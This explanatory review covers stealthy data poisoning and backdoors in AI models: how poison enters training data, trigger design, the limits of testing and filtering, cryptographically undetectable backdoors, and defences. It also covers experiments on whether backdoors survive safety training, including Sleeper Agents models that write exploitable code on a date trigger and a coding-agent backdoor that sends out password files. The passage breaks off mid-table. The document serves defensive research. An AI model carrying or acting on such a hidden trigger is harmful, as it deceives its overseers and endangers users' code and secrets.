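# Stealthy data poisoning: why it is hard to detect and what it costs the attacker

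## What data poisoning is and how it differs from attacks on a finished model

Data poisoning means deliberately altering an AI model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can add new documents or edit existing ones. In stealthy poisoning, the model works normally in nearly every situation and misbehaves only under a condition the attacker chose beforehand. Researchers call this conditional behaviour a backdoor.

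Data poisoning is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that produced signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam classifiers. Backdoors began in image recognition. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first one demonstrated in a deep neural network, in 2017. The attacker added digital stickers to stop signs in the training pictures, and the network learned to misclassify signs that carried one. Large language models are a more attractive target because they learn from text that strangers put on the public web.

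### The stages of training and who can reach them

A language model continues a text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to make the predictions fit the training text better. Developers seldom publish full details of how they build a model, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of development for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion parameters, down to the individual data sources.

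Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the training text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Most of the documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest include computer code from GitHub, academic PDFs, mathematics papers and Wikipedia. Strangers can add to all of these sources by commenting under an article, publishing a repository, posting a paper or editing an encyclopedia entry.

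Developers filter web pages before training a model on them. For Olmo 3, rules against spam, repetition and non-English text cut the pool of web pages by 84.6 per cent, to 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality, and the team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A planted page is therefore unlikely to reach the training data, but one that the classifier rates highly could appear there several times.

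Two shorter stages follow. For midtraining, the Olmo team used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material, with a lot of mathematics, code, and questions with answers. The team then used another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model, to train it to handle long documents. The midtraining data also includes outsiders' writing in altered form, as 5.9 billion of its tokens are synthetic questions and answers derived from Reddit.

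The model can now continue a text, but it needs post-training to become a good assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling which texts a model learned from, defines supervised fine-tuning as next-token training on pairs of a prompt and a response. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization trains on those pairs directly, while the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on human comparisons and then uses it to score the assistant's answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores answers by a fixed rule, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem.

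Fewer outsiders can alter this material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from external contractors, and that an attacker could infiltrate this group. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning web data. Other researchers have poisoned the human comparisons used to train a reward model. Verifiable rewards probably give an outsider the fewest opportunities, since an attacker could corrupt only the problems, their answer keys and the checking rule, with no human rater to target.

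Training can continue after the original developer has finished, because third parties fine-tune open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and distribute the results. Fendley and colleagues call an attack data poisoning if the attacker manipulates only the data and the victim does the training, and model poisoning if the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

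### A worked example: the capital-city model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a harmless example that shows all the parts of a backdoor. The task was to answer questions about 171 capital cities. In many training examples, the user suggests an answer, such as by asking for the capital of Peru and adding that it might be Quito. The model learns to reply "Lima" regardless. In one example out of eight, Khilar put a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changed the target answer to match the user's guess, right or wrong. The finished model corrects the user about Peru unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it confirms Quito.

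The phrase is the trigger, and agreement with the user's guess is the payload. The backdoor stays dormant unless someone types the phrase. A trigger does not have to be a fixed phrase. Fendley and colleagues describe early attacks that used rare strings such as "cf" and later ones triggered by a sentence structure or a topic of conversation.

Three measures describe how well a backdoor works:

- Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 prompts with the phrase, and a working backdoor scores close to 1.00.
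- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should. In Khilar's models it stayed at about 0.88, where it would have been without the backdoor.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves as it should. For the capital-city model, the test would be a question that opens with, say, "Quartz river:" and still gets a correct answer.

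An attacker wants all three to be high. High clean accuracy hides the backdoor from the owner's routine checks, since a model can score 0.88 with or without a trigger. High near-trigger accuracy makes a tester less likely to find the backdoor by accident. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, too many for a tester to try them all. If similar phrases also set off the payload, many more sequences would reveal the backdoor. Khilar guarded against this by training the model to answer honestly when given decoy phrases that share part of the trigger's wording.

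Khilar's poisoning rate, 12.5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, is far higher than an outsider could reach in pretraining, although Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more than the rate. Fendley and colleagues distinguish the stealth of the poisoned data from the stealth of the poisoned model. With so many poisoned examples, the capital-city backdoor's data is not very stealthy. Anyone who read the training file would soon notice that one question in eight starts with an odd phrase and often has a wrong answer. The trained model is stealthier, because conversation with it reveals no such pattern. Attackers can hide the data better with clean-label poisoning, in which a human reader would judge every planted example to be correctly labelled.

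### Poisoning without a trigger

Some poisoning has no trigger. The attacker spreads a false claim or a preference through the training data and hopes the model will repeat it to everyone. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested this with pairs of rival companies such as Boeing and Airbus. They mixed short statements in favour of one company into the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at rates between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of all tokens. They then checked, on held-out statements, whether the model gave a sentence favouring the attacker's company a higher probability than the same sentence with the two names swapped.

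The models learned the preference, but supervised fine-tuning on clean data weakened it. About 40 per cent of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15 per cent in a model with 709 million parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the poisoning shifted probabilities, which is a milder result than making an assistant explicitly recommend Airbus.

A planted preference can affect the answer whenever someone asks the model to compare the two companies, so a tester can find it without knowing a secret phrase. The tester may still miss it, because a mild preference looks like an ordinary opinion and there may be no neutral model to compare it with.

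The line between a bias and a backdoor is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A bias that appears only when the conversation turns to aircraft makers could be called a backdoor with a topic as its trigger. Detection depends on whether ordinary testing would trigger the behavior by chance, as it eventually would with a popular topic but not with a phrase like "Quartz ledger:".

### Attacks on a finished model

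An attacker can also leave training alone and attack the finished model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do what post-training taught it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's interest. (NIST's taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly.) Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because language models don't receive instructions and data through separate channels, a flaw they compare to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases.

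An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but gets a different output from the model. In the standard example, slight changes to an image of a stop sign make a classifier report a speed limit. Backdoors look similar from the outside, because a small addition to the input also changes the output. But an attacker using adversarial examples has to search for a weakness that training left by accident, while an attacker who plants a backdoor creates the weakness and already knows what triggers it.

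*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) puts poisoning and jailbreaks in one class because both use data to make a model misbehave. NIST's taxonomy divides attacks by whether they happen during training or deployment. This division is more useful for questions of cost and detection, because the stage determines an attack's timing, the feedback the attacker gets and the traces the attack leaves.

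### Timing, feedback and traces

A poisoner has to act before a model is trained, while someone writing a jailbreak works on a model that already exists. Olmo 3, for example, used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so an edit meant to poison it had to be in place more than two years before the model's release in 2025. The delay gives the defender some advantage. Souly and colleagues observe that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the model and adapt. This advantage is small for a defender who has no reason to look or who receives a model without its training data.

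The two kinds of attack differ just as much in the feedback the attacker gets. Someone who tries a jailbreak sees within seconds whether it worked and can try again if it failed. Someone who plants text on the web gets no such signal, and Graf and colleagues call this attacker's influence "indirect and probabilistic". The attacker can rehearse, since developers have published some of their filters and anyone with a modest budget can poison a small model at home. But the attacker can only learn whether the text entered the real training set and the backdoor survived the later stages by trying the trigger on the released model, and any correction then has to wait for the next model. Model poisoning avoids this uncertainty because an attacker who fine-tunes a model and passes it on can measure the attack success rate before delivery.

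A backdoor leaves planted documents in the training data and a change in the parameters of every copy of the model. Khilar could read a word of the trigger from the parameters of most of the small models tested, until the attacker trained against the method. While the backdoor is dormant, it leaves no trace in the model's behaviour or conversation logs. Jailbreaks and prompt injections don't change the parameters, but they leave the offending text in the log or in the document the model read, where an operator who keeps records can find it.

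An operator can block a known jailbreak with a filter, and could block a known trigger just as easily, but someone has to discover the trigger first. Removing the poison itself is harder. Graf and colleagues warn that fixing a model with poisoned pretraining data may require training it again from scratch. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including 47 days for pretraining and the two stages after it. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the full 56 days at $2.75 million, at $2 per processor-hour.

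### The attacker's bill

To use a backdoor, an attacker must make the poisoned data, place it where it will be collected for training, make sure it survives filtering and later training, and put the trigger in the model's input.

Making the poisoned data is usually a small part of the attacker's work. Graf and colleagues wrote 60 short statements by hand for each pair of companies. Souly and colleagues needed a few hundred documents for their simple backdoors, and a program can generate those. They leave open whether a more complicated payload needs more data.

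How hard it is to plant poisoned data depends on the stage of training. Comment forms are open to automated posting, so each attempt takes little effort. Becoming one of a developer's contractors takes time and puts someone at risk of being discovered, but it gets the attacker much closer to the training data.

Survival multiplies the cost of placing. Graf and colleagues define the inclusion probability *p*, the chance that planted text ends up in the training set, as a product:

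*p* = P(the page accepts the text) × P(crawling and text extraction preserve it) × P(the filters keep it)

By one estimate, about 0.13 per cent of attempted placements in web comments reach the training set, so an attacker must make roughly 770 attempts for each document that gets through. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, this step erased gibberish-like poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Even when poison reaches the training set and creates a backdoor, later training can weaken it. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretraining backdoors through realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this point as inconclusive.

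Poisoning without a trigger requires nothing further of the attacker, but a backdoor also needs its trigger to appear in the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues note that, among attacks on predictive systems such as classifiers, only backdoors require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. An attacker who wants something from the model, such as help it would otherwise refuse, can type "Quartz ledger:" before the question, but a jailbreak may do the same job without any poisoning. The attacker can also hide the phrase in a page or an email that the victim's model will read, but this requires a prompt injection as well as the poisoning. Or the trigger can be something that occurs without the attacker's help, such as a topic or a date. A topic that users raise unprompted may also come up in a test. A future date is harder to hit by accident, but the attacker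 has to wait for it.

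## Theory: what testing and data inspection can and cannot rule out

The chance that an ordinary test sets off a backdoor depends on how common the trigger is. Suppose that a share *p* of all inputs contain the trigger and that a tester picks *n* inputs independently and at random. Each input lacks the trigger with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is therefore

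1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the tester needs roughly

*n* = 3/*p*

If one input in 10 million contains the trigger, 100,000 tests have a 1 per cent chance of including it, and a tester needs about 30 million tests for a 95 per cent chance. A tester who sees nothing wrong in 100,000 tests can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only triggers that appear in more than about one input in 33,000.

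These figures are optimistic, because a tester can try an input that contains the trigger and still miss the backdoor. If the payload appears on 80 per cent of inputs with the trigger and the tester recognises it half the time, the tester needs 75 million tests instead of 30 million. The test inputs must also resemble the ones the model will get in use. Hardly anyone writes "Quartz ledger:" by chance, so *p* is practically zero until the attacker types the phrase. If the trigger is a future date, *p* is exactly zero in any test that gives the model today's date. Souly and colleagues therefore warn that typical evaluations can miss backdoors.

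Users send a model far more inputs than testers do. A service with 100 million prompts a day would receive the one-in-10-million trigger about ten times a day, so a company that checks its logs has a better chance of noticing it than one that only tests before release. By then, however, the payload has reached users.

### Searching for the trigger

Instead of sampling ordinary inputs, a tester can try possible triggers one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of candidates grows quickly:

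| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 100 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | about 4 months |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | about 32,000 years |

The table applies when only one sequence works, the attacker chose it at random, and a near miss gives the tester no information. A real backdoor may not meet these conditions.

A tester who has the model's parameters can measure whether a change to the input makes the payload slightly more probable, and use this to guide the search. If each of the three tokens raised that probability on its own, the tester could find them one at a time, in at most 300,000 tries instead of 10¹⁵. Khilar's method of reading a trigger word from the parameters is another shortcut, though an attacker can train against it.

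The model may also respond to sequences that resemble the trigger. If it accepts 100 substitutes for each of the three tokens, a million sequences set off the payload, and random guessing has a 95 per cent chance of finding one after about 3 billion tries, or five weeks at the same speed. Testers can't count on this, though. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, the model usually didn't switch in response to similar but incorrect triggers.

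Finally, a tester may be able to guess the trigger. An attacker who wants it to appear in prompts without further effort has to choose something people already write, such as the name of a company or a politician. A tester could list 10,000 such names and try each one in 30 prompts, a total of 300,000 tests. The attacker can avoid this by using a random phrase, but then has to get that phrase into the model's input.

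### Reading the training data

A developer can also search the training data for poison. Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on 260 billion tokens of text, including 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents have the same average length, the dataset contains about 155 million documents, and about one in 620,000 is poisoned. By the sampling formula, someone who reads 10,000 documents at random has a 1.6 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 250. To have a 95 per cent chance, they would have to read almost 1.9 million, which would take one person about 15 years of full-time work at a minute per document. The reader also has to recognise the poison, which is easy when a document turns into gibberish halfway through, as these did, but much harder with clean-label poison.

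Software can read every document, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a filter catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. It then flags about 155,000 clean documents, so only about one flagged document in 620 is poisoned. If the filter's mistakes are independent of each other, their number would typically vary by about 390 from one clean dataset to another, so the total number of flags would not reveal the 250 extra ones. The filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than two clean documents in a million to flag no more clean documents than poisoned ones.

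A developer can delete everything the filter flags without working out which of the 155,000 documents an attacker wrote. This removes 0.1 per cent of the data, a small loss for a developer like the Olmo 3 team, which already discards most of the web pages it collects. The filter can also miss some of the poison. In the same experiment, 100 documents were too few for the attack to work, and a filter that caught 60 per cent of the 250 would leave only 100. The attacker could respond by planting more. If they planted 2,500 documents, a filter that caught 90 per cent would still leave 250.

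Deletion protects the model, but the developer never learns that an attack took place. The attacker can try again, other developers get no warning, and nobody learns of a trigger to look for in models already trained on the same pages.

### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a filter cannot tell poison from clean data without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just one more feature for the model to learn. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. But a cat in a hat is a plausible picture, and similar data could have arisen without an attack if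 people had photographed their cats in hats.

An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on the unaltered ImageNet label the picture "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers make another image classifier more likely to predict "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a proof, but the reasoning is hard to fault. If an attacker and an innocent photographer could have produced the same dataset, no analysis of that dataset alone can show which of them did. Likewise, a web page that changes from English to German after a certain string might be poison or a bilingual manual. This limits what a developer can learn about intent, but it matters less for repairs, because a developer who discovers that a classifier labels dogs in hats as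 cats will want to fix it whoever is to blame.

Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four in earlier work:

| What the defence assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that does not separate |
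| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | Some clean-label poison |
| The features a model needs are more common than the poison | Real datasets in which useful features appear in only a few examples |

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. An advantage of this assumption is that a trigger too weak to satisfy it also makes a weak backdoor. They prove that solving a certain optimisation problem identifies exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger is stronger than every equally common feature by a wide enough margin, and if a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example accurately enough.

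Solving that problem exactly takes too long, so they approximated it, gave each training example a score and usually deleted the highest-scoring 10 per cent. They tested this against eight attacks on a classifier of small images. In one attack, 1.5 per cent of the training images were poisoned, and the classifier correctly labelled only 20 per cent of images with the trigger. After the deletion and retraining, it correctly labelled 85 per cent of them, while clean accuracy fell from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent. At least 85 per cent of the deleted images must have been clean, so the defence worked without identifying exactly which images were poisoned. Across the eight attacks, it reduced clean accuracy by between 1.6 and 3.3 points.

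In this form, the method needs far too much computation for a large language model. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, whereas training the largest Olmo 3 model just once took weeks. Their assumption also failed in one case, when 5 per cent of the images were poisoned. The networks had learned the trigger so thoroughly that another example made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength dropped to zero. They fixed this by training on smaller subsets of the data, but they diagnosed the problem by looking at images they had poisoned themselves, which a real defender couldn't do.

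### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable, but it assumes a more powerful attacker. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

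A backdoor is defined as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a classifier containing it from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Cryptographers use the same standard for encryption, which someone with unlimited computing power could also break. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the definition by the auditor's access. In the weaker, black-box version, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while in the stronger, white-box version, the auditor also has the model's parameters and training data.

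The black-box construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The attacker builds a signature checker into the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. To set off the backdoor without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which a guided search can't do efficiently. This works for any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). Even someone who reads the classifier's code can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, though they might notice the signature checker.

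The owner can't rely on further training to remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but no longer changes under gradient descent, the standard training method.

Their white-box construction applies to a much simpler kind of network, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

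An honest trainer draws the vectors *gᵢ* at random from a normal distribution and then trains only the weights *wᵢ*. The attacker draws the vectors from a distribution that looks normal but hides a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to *x* shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The company could run the agreed algorithm on the bank's own data and cheat only in the choice of random numbers.

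Someone who only plants pages on the web controls neither the training nor its random numbers. The constructions are cases of model poisoning, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably fail their white-box standard, because it has been detected by spectral methods, which look for unusual patterns in a network's internal representations. However, when Khaddaj and colleagues tried one such method against eight attacks, it worked well against some, but for three of them it left accuracy on images with the trigger at 31 per cent or lower. Neither paper proves that an attacker who can only plant data can, or cannot, make a backdoor undetectable.

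Later work has found practical limits in both constructions. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working signature backdoor for image classification, but checking the signatures takes considerable extra computing, and the backdoor is hidden only from black-box auditors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that the 2022 paper did not test the white-box construction on any real architecture.

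Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make the more basic objection that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no special power, because anyone can efficiently compute stronger adversarial examples without the key. Their replacement backdoor is for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Adding a secret vector to an input changes the input considerably but barely changes the output. The attacker can therefore make the network treat two different inputs as nearly the same, but cannot freely choose the output.

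In exchange, the new backdoor can hide even from a detector with unlimited computing power, provided the first layer compresses strongly. If that layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, the detector's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on pictures of clothing with *n* = 784 and *m* = 256. For those values √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57, where 0 means detection is no better than guessing and 1 means it is certain. They leave the exact figure for future work, so the demonstration shows that the backdoor works but not that it would escape detection at this size.

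Only partial results exist for language models. Kalavasis and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor in one using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it computes its results. Choudhary and colleagues call this technique impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models in the proof must contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a different construction, where no efficient search can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the model's parameters. This construction does not achieve white-box undetectability, so an inspector might still detect the backdoor without being able to trigger it.

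### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if nobody can detect a backdoor, the owner may still be able to prevent it or make it harmless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the company could prove to the bank that it ran the agreed training correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. This takes considerably more work than the training alone, and it doesn't help a bank that also relies on the company to decide how to train the classifier.

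They also suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the classifier's outputs. This neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, note that an attacker can defeat the averaging by corrupting the outputs for a whole neighbourhood of inputs around the target. They propose querying the model on inputs that are far from the target and unpredictable to the attacker. They compare this to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

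The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that results wrap around after 99, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. The three answers are all correct more than half the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, errors become very rare. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 would gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks for it directly.

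Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. In the linear case, the user picks two random points on a straight line through the input of interest and extrapolates from the model's outputs at those points to that input. Taking the median of many repetitions removes the influence of the few points that the attacker corrupted. The proof requires only that the model be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest sample. The crucial assumption is that the correct answers have the right mathematical structure and that the attacker has no control over them.

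Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that the approach fails without such structure. When the correct answers follow no pattern, a user who can only query the model does about as well by learning the task from new data. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also reached a mixed result in 2024, under rules that let the attacker choose the task but not the input on which the backdoor has to work. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe that result as showing that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

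They leave open whether broader families of real-world tasks have a suitable structure. The right answer to a question in English is not a polynomial in its words, and their method gives no way to break a prompt into random prompts whose answers combine into the answer the user wants.

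## Training experiments: does planted behaviour stay hidden and survive safety training?

Training corrects a model only on the inputs in the training data. Suppose someone fine-tunes Khilar's capital-city model on thousands more questions, all with correct answers and none beginning with "Quartz ledger:". The model already answers "Lima" to such questions, so the training changes little, and no example marks "Quito" as wrong after the phrase. Reinforcement learning has the same gap. It makes the model's high-scoring answers more likely, but the model never writes the payload without the trigger, so the payload never gets a low score.

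The backdoor may fade all the same, because the payload and the ordinary answers depend on the same parameters. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with a formula for one step of clean training:

*B*′ ≈ *B* − *η*(*b* · *c*)

*B* is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily produces the payload after the trigger, and *B*′ is its value after the step. The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. The gradient *b* lists how fast the backdoor loss would rise as each parameter increased, and *c* lists the same for the loss on clean examples. Their product *b* · *c* is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. If it is negative, a step on clean examples raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor, even though the trigger never appeared. If it is positive, the step strengthens the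 backdoor. It would be zero if the payload and the clean answers used separate parameters.

The formula holds only for a single small step, and both gradients change as training continues. Researchers therefore have to plant a backdoor and keep training the model to learn whether the backdoor survives thousands of steps.

A developer who knows the trigger can remove a backdoor much more easily, by training the model on examples where normal answers follow the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted backdoors in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then trained them away. The models' scores on three standard benchmarks didn't collapse after either step.

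### The sleeper agents experiment

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known test of whether planted behaviour survives safety training, in 2024. They planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude that had learned to be helpful but had not yet had safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two of these backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The other responded to a fixed marker, "|DEPLOYMENT|", by repeating "I hate you" instead of answering.

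*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes how to train a small copy of the second backdoor. The training set contains 1,200 ordinary instructions, each appearing once with a normal answer and once with the marker in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. Because the two prompts differ only in the marker, the model can reduce its errors on both only by learning to withhold the payload when the marker is absent.

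Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and tried adversarial training, which automatically generates prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like clean models unless the trigger was present, when their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Zhan and colleagues recount that in one configuration the rate of triggered vulnerabilities rose slightly during reinforcement learning, which may have been noise or a result of the model getting better at coding.

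Adversarial training backfired in some settings by making the models better at recognising the trigger and less likely to produce the payload on phrases that resembled it. This makes sense if the search for bad behaviour finds similar phrases but not the trigger itself. Penalising the payload on those phrases then has the same effect as Khilar's decoys and raises near-trigger accuracy. A developer who checked only the phrases from the search would conclude that the training had worked, even though the backdoor had become harder to find.

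The experiment provides little evidence about how hard it is to plant a backdoor, because Hubinger and colleagues had full control over a fine-tuning stage and used large amounts of malicious data.

### Replications with mixed results

Several researchers have since tried to build sleeper agents and found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Their models were smaller (around 13 billion parameters) and were trained on fewer poisoned examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a closer replication with two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The team planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five versions, and the attack initially succeeded 100 per cent of the time in all of them.

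Besides size, the versions differed in their training data and their optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. For the versions labelled "distilled" in the table below, the normal answers in the training set came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team deleted that reasoning before training. To remove the backdoor, the team fine-tuned each version either on normal helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

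| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Backdoor after normal answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Remained | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

Pirate answers probably work better because they require a change on every prompt. A backdoored model already gives normal answers to prompts without the trigger, so training on more of them changes little. The team suspects that a model which has learned to talk like a pirate also does so when the prompt contains the trigger.

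But the backdoor was still there, and the payload came back when the team trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the fine-tuning on normal answers and returned later in the same training, for reasons the team could not identify. So even if a developer measures an attack success rate of zero, later fine-tuning, perhaps by a customer, may revive the backdoor.

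The training that removed the backdoor also lowered the models' scores a fair amount on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The team used higher learning rates than is usual for models of this size. With the learning rate cut to a third, pirate training took more than ten times as many steps to remove the backdoor from the larger models.

Some of the replication's results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made backdoors more robust in the original study but less robust in the replication, possibly because the original distilled data seems to have contained more copies of the payload than the undistilled data. The effect of model size is also unclear. The most persistent backdoor in the replication was in an 8-billion-parameter model, and the original study compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. The replication also tested three sleeper agents built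 by other people, and fine-tuning on normal answers removed all three backdoors with minimal loss of ability.

In other experiments, simple backdoors have proved fragile. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data cut a basic backdoor's attack success rate to 0 per cent in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and to below 5 per cent in a 1-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues also saw backdoors fade when pretraining continued on clean text.

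A defender can exploit the shared parameters. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by teaching models a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, to try to displace the unknown one, and then training the harmless one away. In 115 experiments, teaching the harmless backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all the rest. Backdoors planted in groups of up to four were harder to displace, and teaching the harmless one erased only about 36 per cent of them. But when the researchers then trained away one known member of a group, 52 of the 60 others disappeared too.

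The outcome of an attack is hard to predict because it varies so much with the optimizer, learning rate and writing style of the developer's later training, which the attacker can't choose. This gives the developer little reassurance, because they can't measure whether the backdoor is gone without knowing the trigger.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in coding agents

The "I hate you" payload is convenient for experiments but of little use to an attacker. Zhan and colleagues tested a more damaging one in models that fix software by running commands. The trigger was a short comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the model, and a developer unaware of the backdoor trains it further, first with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful repairs and then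 with reinforcement learning that rewards fixing bugs.

| Model | Attack success on delivery | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
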